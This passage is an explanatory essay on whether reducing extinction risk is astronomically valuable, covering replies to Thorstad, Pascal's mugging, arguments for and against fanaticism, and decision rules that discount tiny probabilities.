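Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, reaches a conclusion like Thorstad's by a different argument. He starts with a standard calculation in which a dollar lowers the risk of extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ and the future holds 1.4 × 10⁵² lives on average, so each dollar saves 3 × 10³⁹ lives. He rejects this calculation because it assumes that preventing extinction makes every possible future more likely in the same proportion.

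When extinction risk falls, Grilo expects most of the probability to move to futures only slightly better than early extinction. A world that narrowly avoids a catastrophe in 2049 might suffer one in 2050. He compares the expected-value calculation to finding a pen missing from your desk after ten minutes and thinking it is as likely to be millions of kilometres away as somewhere in the house. Programmes with measurable effects, such as those in global health, also seem to lose their influence within a few centuries at most.

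Owen Cotton-Barratt replied with a hypothetical 1 per cent risk that the universe ends at once, with no effect on anything if it doesn't. Removing that risk raises the expected value of the future by 1 per cent of its original value, however large that is. Grilo accepted this, but thought removing such a sudden and total risk would be practically impossible. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that birth takes up about a millionth of a life, yet good care during it can add decades.

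For illustration, Grilo measures the size of the future in single lives and assumes that the extra probability shrinks exponentially as that size grows. Preventing extinction would then hardly ever lead to even a thousand more lives, which can't be right for a planet of eight billion people. A more sensible scale would be the population of a few centuries, and the result would then closely resemble Thorstad's model, in which each further century is a fifth less likely than the last. So Grilo's argument also depends on whether the risk stays high. If it falls far enough, avoiding a catastrophe now can lead to a very long future.

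### A small credence in a long future

In his reply, *Rule high stakes in, not out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that Thorstad's doubts, even if they are correct, don't lower the expected stakes enough. A 99 per cent chance of low stakes has little effect on the expected stakes, which depend mostly on the other 1 per cent. In the example above, Bostrom's reduction was worth 80 million lives under the time of perils. Someone who gives that scenario a credence of 1 per cent, and otherwise expects a constant 20 per cent risk, should value the reduction at about 800,000 lives. That is a little less than the million lives in Bostrom's comparison, but 1,600 times the 500 lives the reduction is worth under constant risk.

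Uncertainty that covers several orders of magnitude has the same effect. Suppose someone's best guess is that the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, but she thinks it could easily be ten times too high or too low. If she gives equal credence to 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, the average is:

(10¹⁵ + 10¹⁷) ÷ 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶

Suppose someone's middle guess at the size of the loss is 10¹⁶, but she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷. The average of those two numbers is about five times her middle guess, and 99 per cent of it comes from the larger number. If she is unsure by three orders of magnitude in each direction, the average of 10¹³ and 10¹⁹ is about 500 times her middle guess. The average rises as she becomes less certain, provided that her uncertainty is symmetrical in orders of magnitude.

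Someone unsure of the risk has to calculate the value of reducing it under each possibility before averaging. Suppose she gives equal credence to a risk of 20 per cent and a risk of 0.02 per cent in every century. Putting the average risk, about 10 per cent, into Thorstad's formula values Bostrom's reduction at 1,000 lives. But the two possibilities give values of 500 and 500,000 lives, which average about 250,000. A fair chance that the risk has been low all along is enough to produce this higher value, even without a time of perils.

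The blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies this reasoning to the largest estimates in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever become practically immune to extinction, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together these make reducing the risk a hundred times less valuable. Giving 10⁵² future lives a credence of only 0.01 per cent lowers the value by another four orders of magnitude. Reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ would still save 10²⁶ lives in expectation. He treats falling birth rates the same way, supposing a 1 per cent chance that humanity tries to create as many people as possible, which lowers the figure by only two more orders of magnitude.

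### Small probabilities again

These replies keep the large numbers by reintroducing small probabilities. In the blogger's example, the chance that the action secures the enormous future is 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁶. Tarsney anticipated this problem and found that the case for longtermism looks robust for anyone willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that otherwise it may depend on factual claims that are plausible but not obvious.

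In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad calls the replies a gambit and complains that they give a claim a probability such as 1 per cent without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most detailed claims about the distant future must be very improbable, because at most one of them can be true.

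The version of the time of perils he has in mind combines several strong claims: existential risk is 10 to 20 per cent this century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that these claims together deserve a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

In the comments, David Mathers gave good reasons to treat the two hypotheses differently. The time of carols is far more specific, and hardly anyone would want it, whereas people generally want humanity to survive and are likely to work towards it for as long as there are people. Chappell added that Thorstad can't treat his low starting probability as the default and demand that everyone else justify a higher one. He also objected that his post was about how averages work and did not try to show that the figure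 should be 1 per cent.

Even if the time of perils is "probably false", an argument that needs only a modest chance of it can still hold, though that chance needs some support. The conjunction is also less demanding than Thorstad makes it sound. For the stakes to be large, only the long-run risk has to be tiny. Risk today doesn't have to be high, because a risk that is low now and stays low also gives a long future.

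Thorstad's strongest point is that the estimate shrinks each time someone uses the gambit. Starting from Bostrom's 100 million lives, a 1 per cent chance of lasting safety leaves a million. A further 1 per cent chance that the population doesn't dwindle leaves 10,000, and another doubt of the same size leaves 100. Starting from 10⁵² lives, the same three doubts hardly matter, which is why the blogger can dismiss them as a few orders of magnitude. But the argument then depends on simulated minds throughout the reachable universe rather than the modest future that Bostrom thought would be enough.

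For a large programme, the credence needed is less extreme. On Tarsney's figures, the $250 billion for health systems had one chance in 100,000 of preventing extinction. If a long and safe future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, and other futures count for little, the programme saves, in expectation, 10¹¹ lives multiplied by the credence that such a future would follow. The same money would save about 71 million people through the best public health charities, if they could spend that much without their costs rising. The two options save equal numbers at a credence of about one in 1,400, so a reader should prefer the programme at a credence of 1 per cent but public health at one in 100,000.

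## Pascal's mugging and the case for fanaticism

Anyone who multiplies a probability of 10⁻²⁶ by 10⁵² lives is likely to be accused of falling for a Pascal's mugging. The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a short way to write enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger.

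Yudkowsky chose this number because its description is so short. On the theory of probability he was testing, each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. If naming a bigger number takes 100 extra digits, the threat's probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but the number of victims can grow by far more, so the stranger can always increase the threatened harm faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI built to follow the calculation strictly would pay without such doubts.

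In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into a promise and uses smaller numbers. His victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on God because heaven would be infinitely good. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay him tomorrow with enormous interest. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the 10 livres in the wallet, but a much lower chance that he will return 20,000 livres. This defence works as long as Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows.

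The mugger gets round it by claiming magic powers and asking how likely he is to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain, in days, is:

(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet. He can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, because everything in the offer is finite.

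Pascal may have erred by assigning the same probability to promises of every size. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* discusses a remedy from the economist Robin Hanson, the "leverage penalty". Hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* other people, so a claim to be in that position should lose credibility in proportion to *N*. The mugger would then gain nothing by promising more. Yudkowsky objects that someone who reasoned this way would have to dismiss even overwhelming evidence of the mugger's powers. The penalty would also count against anyone who claims to affect 10¹⁶ future lives, although people today have better evidence about their place in history than Pascal has about the mugger.

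### A plague and a pint

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic with research on existential risk. In a pub, a mugger shows a descendant of Pascal some papers by Bostrom and others, and gets him to agree that 10¹⁶ people could live if humanity survives. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing the only vaccine, and its electricity supplier will cut it off unless someone buys one more pint for £2. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the rest of the story, if the plague is real, one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is:

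10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10

Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out from some other cause before the billion years are up. He puts the chance at 99 per cent, so the mugger divides his estimate by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days (the mugger mistakenly says 200). Giving £2 to the best global health charities would add roughly ten days of life.

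Pascal could have given the mugger a better answer using Thorstad's arithmetic. If a billion people live in each century and each century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, surviving the plague secures only five billion lives on average. The pint is then worth a few hours of life, and the charities do more good. But the mugger could reply that humanity might settle the galaxy, which would greatly increase the number of lives at stake.

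The mugger has a worse warning for Pascal. Tiny effects on the future of humanity will now bear on every choice he makes. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one of them passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a nuclear treaty. Pascal invents an offsetting benefit. The same shop has calming blue packaging, so some future leader who buys food there may make fewer rash decisions. He concludes that the risks balance out. The mugger answers that they are very unlikely to balance exactly, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference in probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth one life in expectation.

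### What separates a mugging from a long shot

A tiny probability alone doesn't make something a Pascal's mugging. On Tarsney's figures, a dollar spent on health systems has an even smaller chance of preventing extinction than Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise. But the dollar, like a vote, is a small part of a larger effort, while the mugger's magic is not.

Muggers also tend to have no credible account of how the payment would bring about the result. Bostrom's mugger says only that he is an Operator from the Seventh Dimension. Balfour's mugger explains every step, but a causal story isn't enough unless someone with nothing to gain can check it. Astronomers can check an asteroid's orbit, and the World Bank has estimated what better health systems would cost. With AI, researchers can test whether a technique changes how a model behaves, but they cannot yet test whether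 that change would prevent extinction.

Paying the mugger may be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, in which case the expected benefit and harm cancel. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why handing over five dollars should make the deaths less likely. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and a third doubted that this holds for beings from outside the world. Cancelling is easier in Pascal's original wager, because for every god who rewards believers there could be one who rewards only atheists, and both rewards are infinite. With finite payoffs, the expected benefit and harm must be exactly equal to cancel. It is easier to argue that asteroid telescopes are more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one than to argue the same for AI safety research.

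The clearest difference is that a mugger chooses the size of the payoff after hearing how much his victim doubts him. A stranger who knows that large numbers persuade people will name one whether or not it is true, so the number is not evidence of the real payoff. A person who pays also invites more muggers. One contributor to *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, an online forum discussion, suggests that an expected-value maximiser could refuse for strategic reasons like these, but has no worked-out rule.

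Extinction risk differs from the mugging in that asteroids don't respond to incentives and the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives comes from how long the Earth will stay habitable. But a defender of extinction-risk work who answers each new doubt by raising the figure to 10³² and then 10⁵² is arguing much as the mugger does, even if every figure has a basis in physics.

### What fanaticism claims

These differences give good reasons to refuse particular muggers, but they don't settle what to do when the tiny probability is genuine and nobody is cheating. Fanaticism is one answer. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a probability *p* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

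A fanatic doesn't have to accept every offer, because the payoff *V* needed to justify accepting may be larger than anything on offer. Bostrom's Pascal could be a fanatic and still keep his wallet if his credence in the mugger's promises fell fast enough as the promises grew. Someone can also act on Bostrom's risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ without being a fanatic, since they might refuse to act on any probability below 10⁻¹².

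Fanaticism is also different from maximising expected value, which leads to fanaticism only if value has no upper limit. In that case, some *V* is always larger than *v* ÷ *p*. If no outcome can be worth more than *M*, a gamble whose probability of success is below *v* ÷ *M* always has an expected value below *v*.

A person can also be a fanatic without maximising expected value. Suppose someone ranks gambles by the average square root of the number of lives saved. She prefers saving 100 people for certain, which scores 10, to a 2 per cent chance of saving 10,000, which scores 2, although the gamble saves twice as many people on average. Yet she will give up saving *v* people for certain to take a gamble with any probability *p* of success, however small, if it could save more than *v* ÷ *p*² people.

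Wilkinson's test case is a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research could allow infinitely many blissful lives. Under fanaticism, the donor should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

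Most people find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* grants that first reactions can mislead, but says that convictions against fanaticism grow stronger with reflection.

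### One small step at a time

The simplest argument for fanaticism reaches the absurd gamble through a series of attractive trades. In Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

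| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each ticket seems better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, the last ticket is better than the first, even though its holder almost certainly dies that night. More trades would bring the chance of survival arbitrarily close to zero.

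Someone with a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years might stop trading early because she thinks she now has too much to lose. Beckstead and Thomas answer this objection with a case in which each step risks very little. A raffle starts with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. The first change makes 99 out of 100 winning tickets save 10,000 people and the other one save 999, which is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one life off the lesser prize. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves no one. Anyone who approved of every change has accepted a slightly lower probability in return for a vastly larger prize, as in the devil's trades.

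In the forum discussion, another contributor objected that Wilkinson's version of the argument assumes that the same proportional drop is acceptable at every stage. The acceptable drops might instead shrink. If they were 0.1 per cent, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, the chance would never fall below about 99.8 per cent, however many trades the person made. But if her chance were just above that limit, she would have to refuse any prize, however large, that required going even slightly below it.

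Such a refusal is strange, but it isn't contradictory. Wilkinson concedes that nothing except intuition stands against it, and so he offers further arguments.

### Tiny differences and distant planets

Suppose that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, however large the prize. Wilkinson asks whether such a gamble could still be better than saving fewer people. If a large enough prize makes it better than saving one person, multiplying both the prize and the number of people saved by 1,000 should not change the ranking. But then the gamble with the larger prize would be better than saving 1,000 people, which contradicts the starting assumption. Avoiding the contradiction requires letting the ranking change only because the numbers are bigger.

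If the gamble is instead worse than even the smallest certain good, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, where an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper points out that people would then sometimes need perfectly precise probabilities to know which option was better.

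A critic of fanaticism can accept that scale matters. A government might reasonably take a gamble with ten lives that it would refuse to take with everyone's, because it wants to be confident of a tolerable outcome. Wilkinson answers that each extra life adds the same value, but that doesn't settle how much risk to take with the total. Fanatics are also very sensitive to small differences in probability, since a large enough prize can decide a choice at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ but has no weight at zero. Wilkinson considers the step from impossible to possible a difference in kind, but nobody can measure that step.

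Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, gives a simple version. Suppose a donor can add one happy life for certain, or take a 2 per cent chance of adding 99. A distant planet has a 2 per cent chance of containing no happy lives and a 1 per cent chance of containing each number from 1 to 98. The donor can't affect the planet, but the gamble happens to pay off exactly when the planet is empty. These are the chances of each total for the donor's lives and the planet's together:

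| Total happy lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 98 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the certain life | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| With the gamble | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The gamble is better here by stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone rejects. It is at least as likely as the certain option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach any given total above 1. If a planet that the donor can't affect should make no difference to her choice, the gamble must also be better without that planet. The same construction works with two chances in a billion of adding about a billion lives, and with any smaller probability. Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to let the distant planet affect what she does on Earth.

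She might not mind, because the gamble pays off only when the planet is empty. It therefore insures against an almost lifeless universe, which seems reasonable to want. Wilkinson's own version avoids this reply by making the distant events independent of the gamble. A person who is unsure how well people lived in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago may have to prefer the gamble, even though she knows she would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists found.

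Results by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, which Kosonen explains, are a stronger objection to these arguments. The principle that distant uncertainty is irrelevant contradicts stochastic dominance once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose one game gives 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on how many times someone flips a coin before it lands heads, and a poorer game gives one life fewer in each case. Playing the poorer game on two planets should be worse than playing the better game on both. But a second coin flip can link the two poorer games by deciding which planet gets one life, while the other gets twice the better game's prize, minus one. Each planet still has exactly the odds of the poorer game, yet their total is always the same as if both had received the better game's prize.

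Defenders can limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes or to independent events. That restores the argument, but they then need a reason for the limit other than avoiding the contradiction.

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends fanaticism with a rescue case. A volcano threatens two islands, and a boat has time to reach only one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, where one person lives, but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large island, where four people live. Suppose the captain doesn't know which of the five is on the small island. Sailing there gives each of them a 3 in 15 chance of rescue, while sailing to the large island gives each a 4 in 15 chance (4/5 × 1/3). The large island is therefore the better choice for everyone. It shouldn't matter who is on which island, so the large island is also the better choice when the captain knows. By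 the same reasoning, any chance of reaching the large island, however small, is worth taking if enough people live there.

This argument doesn't depend on a view about risk to a single person, since everyone prefers a higher chance of rescue. But all five people already exist and will die without help, and the argument doesn't show that the same reasoning applies to creating lives.

Kowalczyk also explains why people may be right to distrust particular fanatical verdicts even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, which is an average of 1.25 lives saved. If that chance could be off by plus or minus 1 in 100 quadrillion, the average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and nobody could be confident that the donation was better than saving one person for certain. This is a good reason for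 doubt when the margin is thin, but a prize 1,000 times larger would raise even the lowest figure to 250 lives.

### A gamble better than all its prizes

The best-known case against fanaticism comes from the St Petersburg game, the coin game above that gives 2, 4, 8 or more lives. The chance of 2 lives is a half, the chance of 4 is a quarter, and so on, so the expected number is:

(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

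The game's expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected lives therefore prefers playing the game to receiving any prize it could give her.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatic faces a game of this kind, whether or not she maximises expected value. The first prize is so good that a half chance of it is better than some certain good. The second is so good that a quarter chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and so on forever, with the probability halving each time. For the fanatic, a game that gives each prize with its matching probability is better than any of the prizes.

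Kosonen uses this to show how a fanatic can be led into a bad bargain. Suppose the fanatic holds a ticket for a slightly improved game in which every prize is one life larger. After the coin is flipped, she learns her prize, perhaps 17 lives. Whatever the prize is, she would rather have a ticket for the ordinary game, so she pays $100 to swap. She now has a worse ticket than she started with and is $100 poorer. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 beforehand to stop herself from swapping, although she could have kept the better ticket for free by turning down every offer.

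This argument depends on the game's prizes having no limit. If the game ended without a prize after 100 flips, its expected value would be only 100 lives, and the player would keep any prize larger than that. A fanatic can therefore say that the case shows only that infinity is strange. Russell's contradiction also depends on infinitely many outcomes, so setting infinite cases aside rescues the arguments for fanaticism from it and also removes this argument against fanaticism.

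Fanatics have a harder time ignoring the possibility of infinite value. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but as fanatics they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value, and would keep looking until they were completely certain that there was none.

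### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to rank gambles must have one of three unwelcome features:

- A **reckless** theory gives up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. This is fanaticism under another name.
- A **timid** theory sometimes rejects an increase in the prize, however large, to avoid an arbitrarily slight drop in its probability.
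- A **non-transitive** theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The devil's tickets show why there is no fourth possibility. Someone who accepts every trade and keeps her rankings transitive is reckless. To avoid that, she must refuse a trade or deny that the last ticket is better than the first. If she thinks the last ticket is worse than the first, she could never settle on a choice when offered all the tickets at once, because for each one there is another she prefers.

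A person who rejects recklessness may still end up acting recklessly. Suppose she thinks a timid theory is probably right but gives a reckless one a 1 per cent credence. If she weights moral theories by her credence in them, as expected utility theory weights outcomes by their probability, she will follow the reckless theory whenever the prize is large enough, because its stakes can grow without limit. She can avoid this by following whichever theory she finds most probable, but then she ignores all the others, however much is at stake.

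Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism across the board conflicts with three very plausible principles, including that preferences should not be circular. He finds the premises needed to prove even a weak form of fanaticism much more contentious, and suggests that people may have preferences with gaps, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Tarsney (2026) defends a similar middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. On this view, two donors could agree on every probability and every number of lives, choose differently between malaria nets and a 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ chance of preventing extinction, and both be rational.

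## Rules that limit the weight of small probabilities

Someone who uses expected value to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but refuses to pay Pascal's mugger, needs a rule for when a small probability stops counting. Philosophers have proposed several rules, and the following case shows how they differ. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10 per cent. If humanity survives, 10¹⁶ more people will live; otherwise no one else will. A donor can either save one extra life for sure, whether or not humanity survives, or lower the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁰. An expected-value maximiser lowers the probability of extinction, because doing so is worth a million lives in expectation.

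### Ignoring improbable outcomes

The oldest rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived it. Its supporters disagree about what counts as small. Barrett lists thresholds of one in 10,000 from the naturalist Buffon, one in 144,768 from Condorcet, and one in two quadrillion from Monton. Buffon and Condorcet based theirs on everyday risks that people ignore. Under Monton's threshold, a player of the St Petersburg game ignores every prize after the fiftieth flip, so the game is worth about 50 lives instead of infinitely many (Barrett gives 46).

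The simplest version fails when an option has many possible outcomes. In a raffle with 20,000 equally likely tickets, one ticket might save 2 people, the next 3, and so on up to 20,001. Each outcome's probability, one in 20,000, is below Buffon's threshold, so someone who uses that threshold would ignore them all and prefer to save one person for sure, although every ticket saves more. She could instead ignore only outcomes that are far less probable than the likeliest one, but her choice would still depend on how finely she divides the outcomes, for example on whether stopping a plague on Monday and stopping it on Tuesday count as one outcome or two.

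In the extinction case, her choice depends on whether she ignores improbable outcomes or improbable states of the world. A state is a way the world might be that determines the outcome of each choice. If she ignores improbable outcomes, she still chooses to reduce the risk, because the outcomes are survival and extinction and neither is improbable. But her donation prevents extinction only in a state with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If she ignores that state, she saves the one life instead. She would ignore it under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold but count it under Monton's.

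### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids the problem of how to divide outcomes. The donor ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme ones at each end, up to perhaps 0.01 per cent of the probability. She then compares expected values over the remaining outcomes, and uses expected values over all outcomes only to break ties.

Barrett describes a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for sure or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. The research is worth a billion lives in expectation, but under tail discounting she ignores that chance and saves the thousand. Now suppose there is already a 1 per cent chance that the 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever she does. Such a future is no longer in the ignored tail, so the extra 10⁻¹⁸ counts in full and she should fund the research, although all that has changed is a probability she can't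 affect.

The extinction case works the same way. Survival has a probability of 90 per cent and extinction 10 per cent. Neither is in a tail, so the donor counts the reduction as worth a million lives, just as an expected-value maximiser would. She would save the one life instead only if the total risk of extinction were below her 0.01 per cent threshold.

Tail discounting has the odd consequence that a donor may have reason to pay for asteroid telescopes only because AI is dangerous. The risk of extinction from a large impact was only about one in 150 million, which would put extinction far inside the tail if impacts were the only danger. But if AI makes extinction 5 per cent likely, extinction is no longer in the tail, and every small reduction in its probability counts, whatever the source.

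Tail discounting can also lead someone to pay twice for something she could have had for nothing. Barrett imagines two boxes and, to keep the numbers simple, a person who ignores chances of 5 per cent or less:

| | Winning boxes (5%) | Winning boxes (5%) | Losing boxes (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Suppose someone who ignores very small probabilities is choosing between two boxes, Risky and Safe. She ignores Risky's small chance of containing a million dollars and values Risky at $20 and Safe at $109, so she pays a little to have Safe. Then she learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has an even chance of containing a million dollars, and she doesn't ignore a chance that large. If they aren't, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. Either way, she pays again to swap and ends up with the box she first turned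 down. Barrett replies that fanatics fare worse, because the St Petersburg game can make them pay any finite amount to swap.

### Counting only the difference one makes

Barrett is most attracted to difference-making discounting. The donor first works out what her choice would change in each state of the world, and then applies tail discounting to those changes. In the research example, the 1 per cent chance of a wonderful future doesn't count because she doesn't affect it, and she ignores the remaining 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making an enormous difference. In the extinction case, she ignores the 10⁻¹⁰ chance and saves the one life.

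This rule matches the ordinary objection to long shots better than tail discounting does, but it can lead a person to pay for a series of swaps that returns her to where she started. Suppose she again ignores chances of 5 per cent or less, and is certain to receive $1 million. She would pay a little to swap this for a 95 per cent chance of the million plus a sure $50, because she ignores the 5 per cent chance of losing the million. For the same reason, she would then pay to swap that for a 90 per cent chance of the million plus a sure $100. But going back to the certain million would raise her chance by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so she would pay a third time to swap back.

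As with Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold, the verdict depends on how many people decide together. Ten million donors who each ignore a 10⁻¹⁰ reduction in existential risk save ten million lives instead, but together they could have lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which is above even Buffon's threshold.

Tarsney also raises the possibility that history is very sensitive to small events, in which case every choice may have a substantial chance of preventing extinction and an almost equal chance of causing it. Neither chance would then be small enough to ignore, so the donor would again have to compare expected values.

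Anyone who adopts a threshold for negligible probabilities must also refuse one of the devil's trades, in which each ticket offers far more life at a slightly lower probability. Stopping at exactly one in 144,768 looks ridiculous. Barrett answers that the threshold is vague, like the threshold for baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, and a slight drop never seems to make a probability negligible, but enough of these small changes do. This explains well why each trade looks attractive even though the final ticket looks terrible.

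### Bounded utility

The orthodox way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can count, without changing the probabilities. The donor maximises expected utility, where utility rises with every life saved but never exceeds a ceiling. Suppose every hundred lives saved halve the remaining gap to the ceiling. Saving 1,000 people halves it ten times, which closes all but 1/1,024 of the gap. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²⁷ lives closes only a billionth of the gap on average, so the donor saves the 1,000 people.

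She would also save the thousand if the research had a 90 per cent chance of success, because 90 per cent of the gap is less than 99.9 per cent. Barrett uses a similar case to argue that bounded utility doesn't address the original worry, which was about chasing tiny probabilities, not chances as high as 90 per cent. If her utility curve levelled off more slowly, she would take the 90 per cent chance, but she would also take gambles with a much lower chance of success.

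In the extinction case, suppose every trillion lives halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. Survival then brings the world almost to the ceiling and extinction leaves it at the bottom, so the reduction in risk has an expected gain of 10⁻¹⁰ of the whole distance. The extra life adds almost nothing if humanity survives and about 7 × 10⁻¹³ of the distance if it dies out. Since the chance of extinction is one in ten, the life's expected gain is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the distance. The reduction is therefore worth about 1,400 times as much as the life.

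The donor would save the life only if her utility curve were very steep, with the distance to the ceiling halving at least once every 700 million lives or so. Tarsney points out that a lower baseline risk can make bounded utility favour the reduction even more strongly, because the safer humanity is, the more likely the extra life is to go to a world already near the ceiling, where it adds little utility.

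### Refusing every long shot

Tail discounting and bounded utility both work when someone must choose between a sure good and a tiny chance of an enormous one. Tarsney argues that real choices are almost never like this. A candidate could easily win or lose whether or not one particular person votes, and humanity could easily survive or die out whether or not one particular donor gives. The vote or the gift only slightly changes the probabilities. People who find it absurd to give up a sure good for a tiny chance will probably find it just as absurd to give one up for a tiny shift in probability.

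Quantile discounting covers both kinds of choice. It compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst outcomes to their best. If one option is better across a wide range of percentiles and the other is better only across a very narrow range, the first ranks higher, no matter how much better the second is within that narrow range.

For example, a donor can either save ten people for sure or raise a project's chance of saving a million others from 60 to 60.5 per cent, which is worth 5,000 lives in expectation. Raising the chance gives a better result only between percentiles 39.5 and 40, where the project would succeed instead of failing. If she ignores ranges narrower than one percentage point, she saves the ten. In the extinction case, reducing the risk gives a better result only in a range 10⁻¹⁰ wide near the tenth percentile, so she saves the one life.

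Tarsney shows that a rule like this leads to circular preferences. Suppose a wheel has 1,000 equally likely slots, each of which saves 1,000 people, and someone always prefers saving one more life for sure to any one-in-a-thousand shift in probability. She is offered a change that adds one person saved to every slot and then subtracts 1,000 from slot 1. She accepts, because the result is better in 999 of the 1,000 slots. She then accepts the same change for slot 2, slot 3, and so on. After 1,000 changes, each of which she considered an improvement, every slot has gained and lost 1,000 people, so the wheel is exactly as it was at the start.

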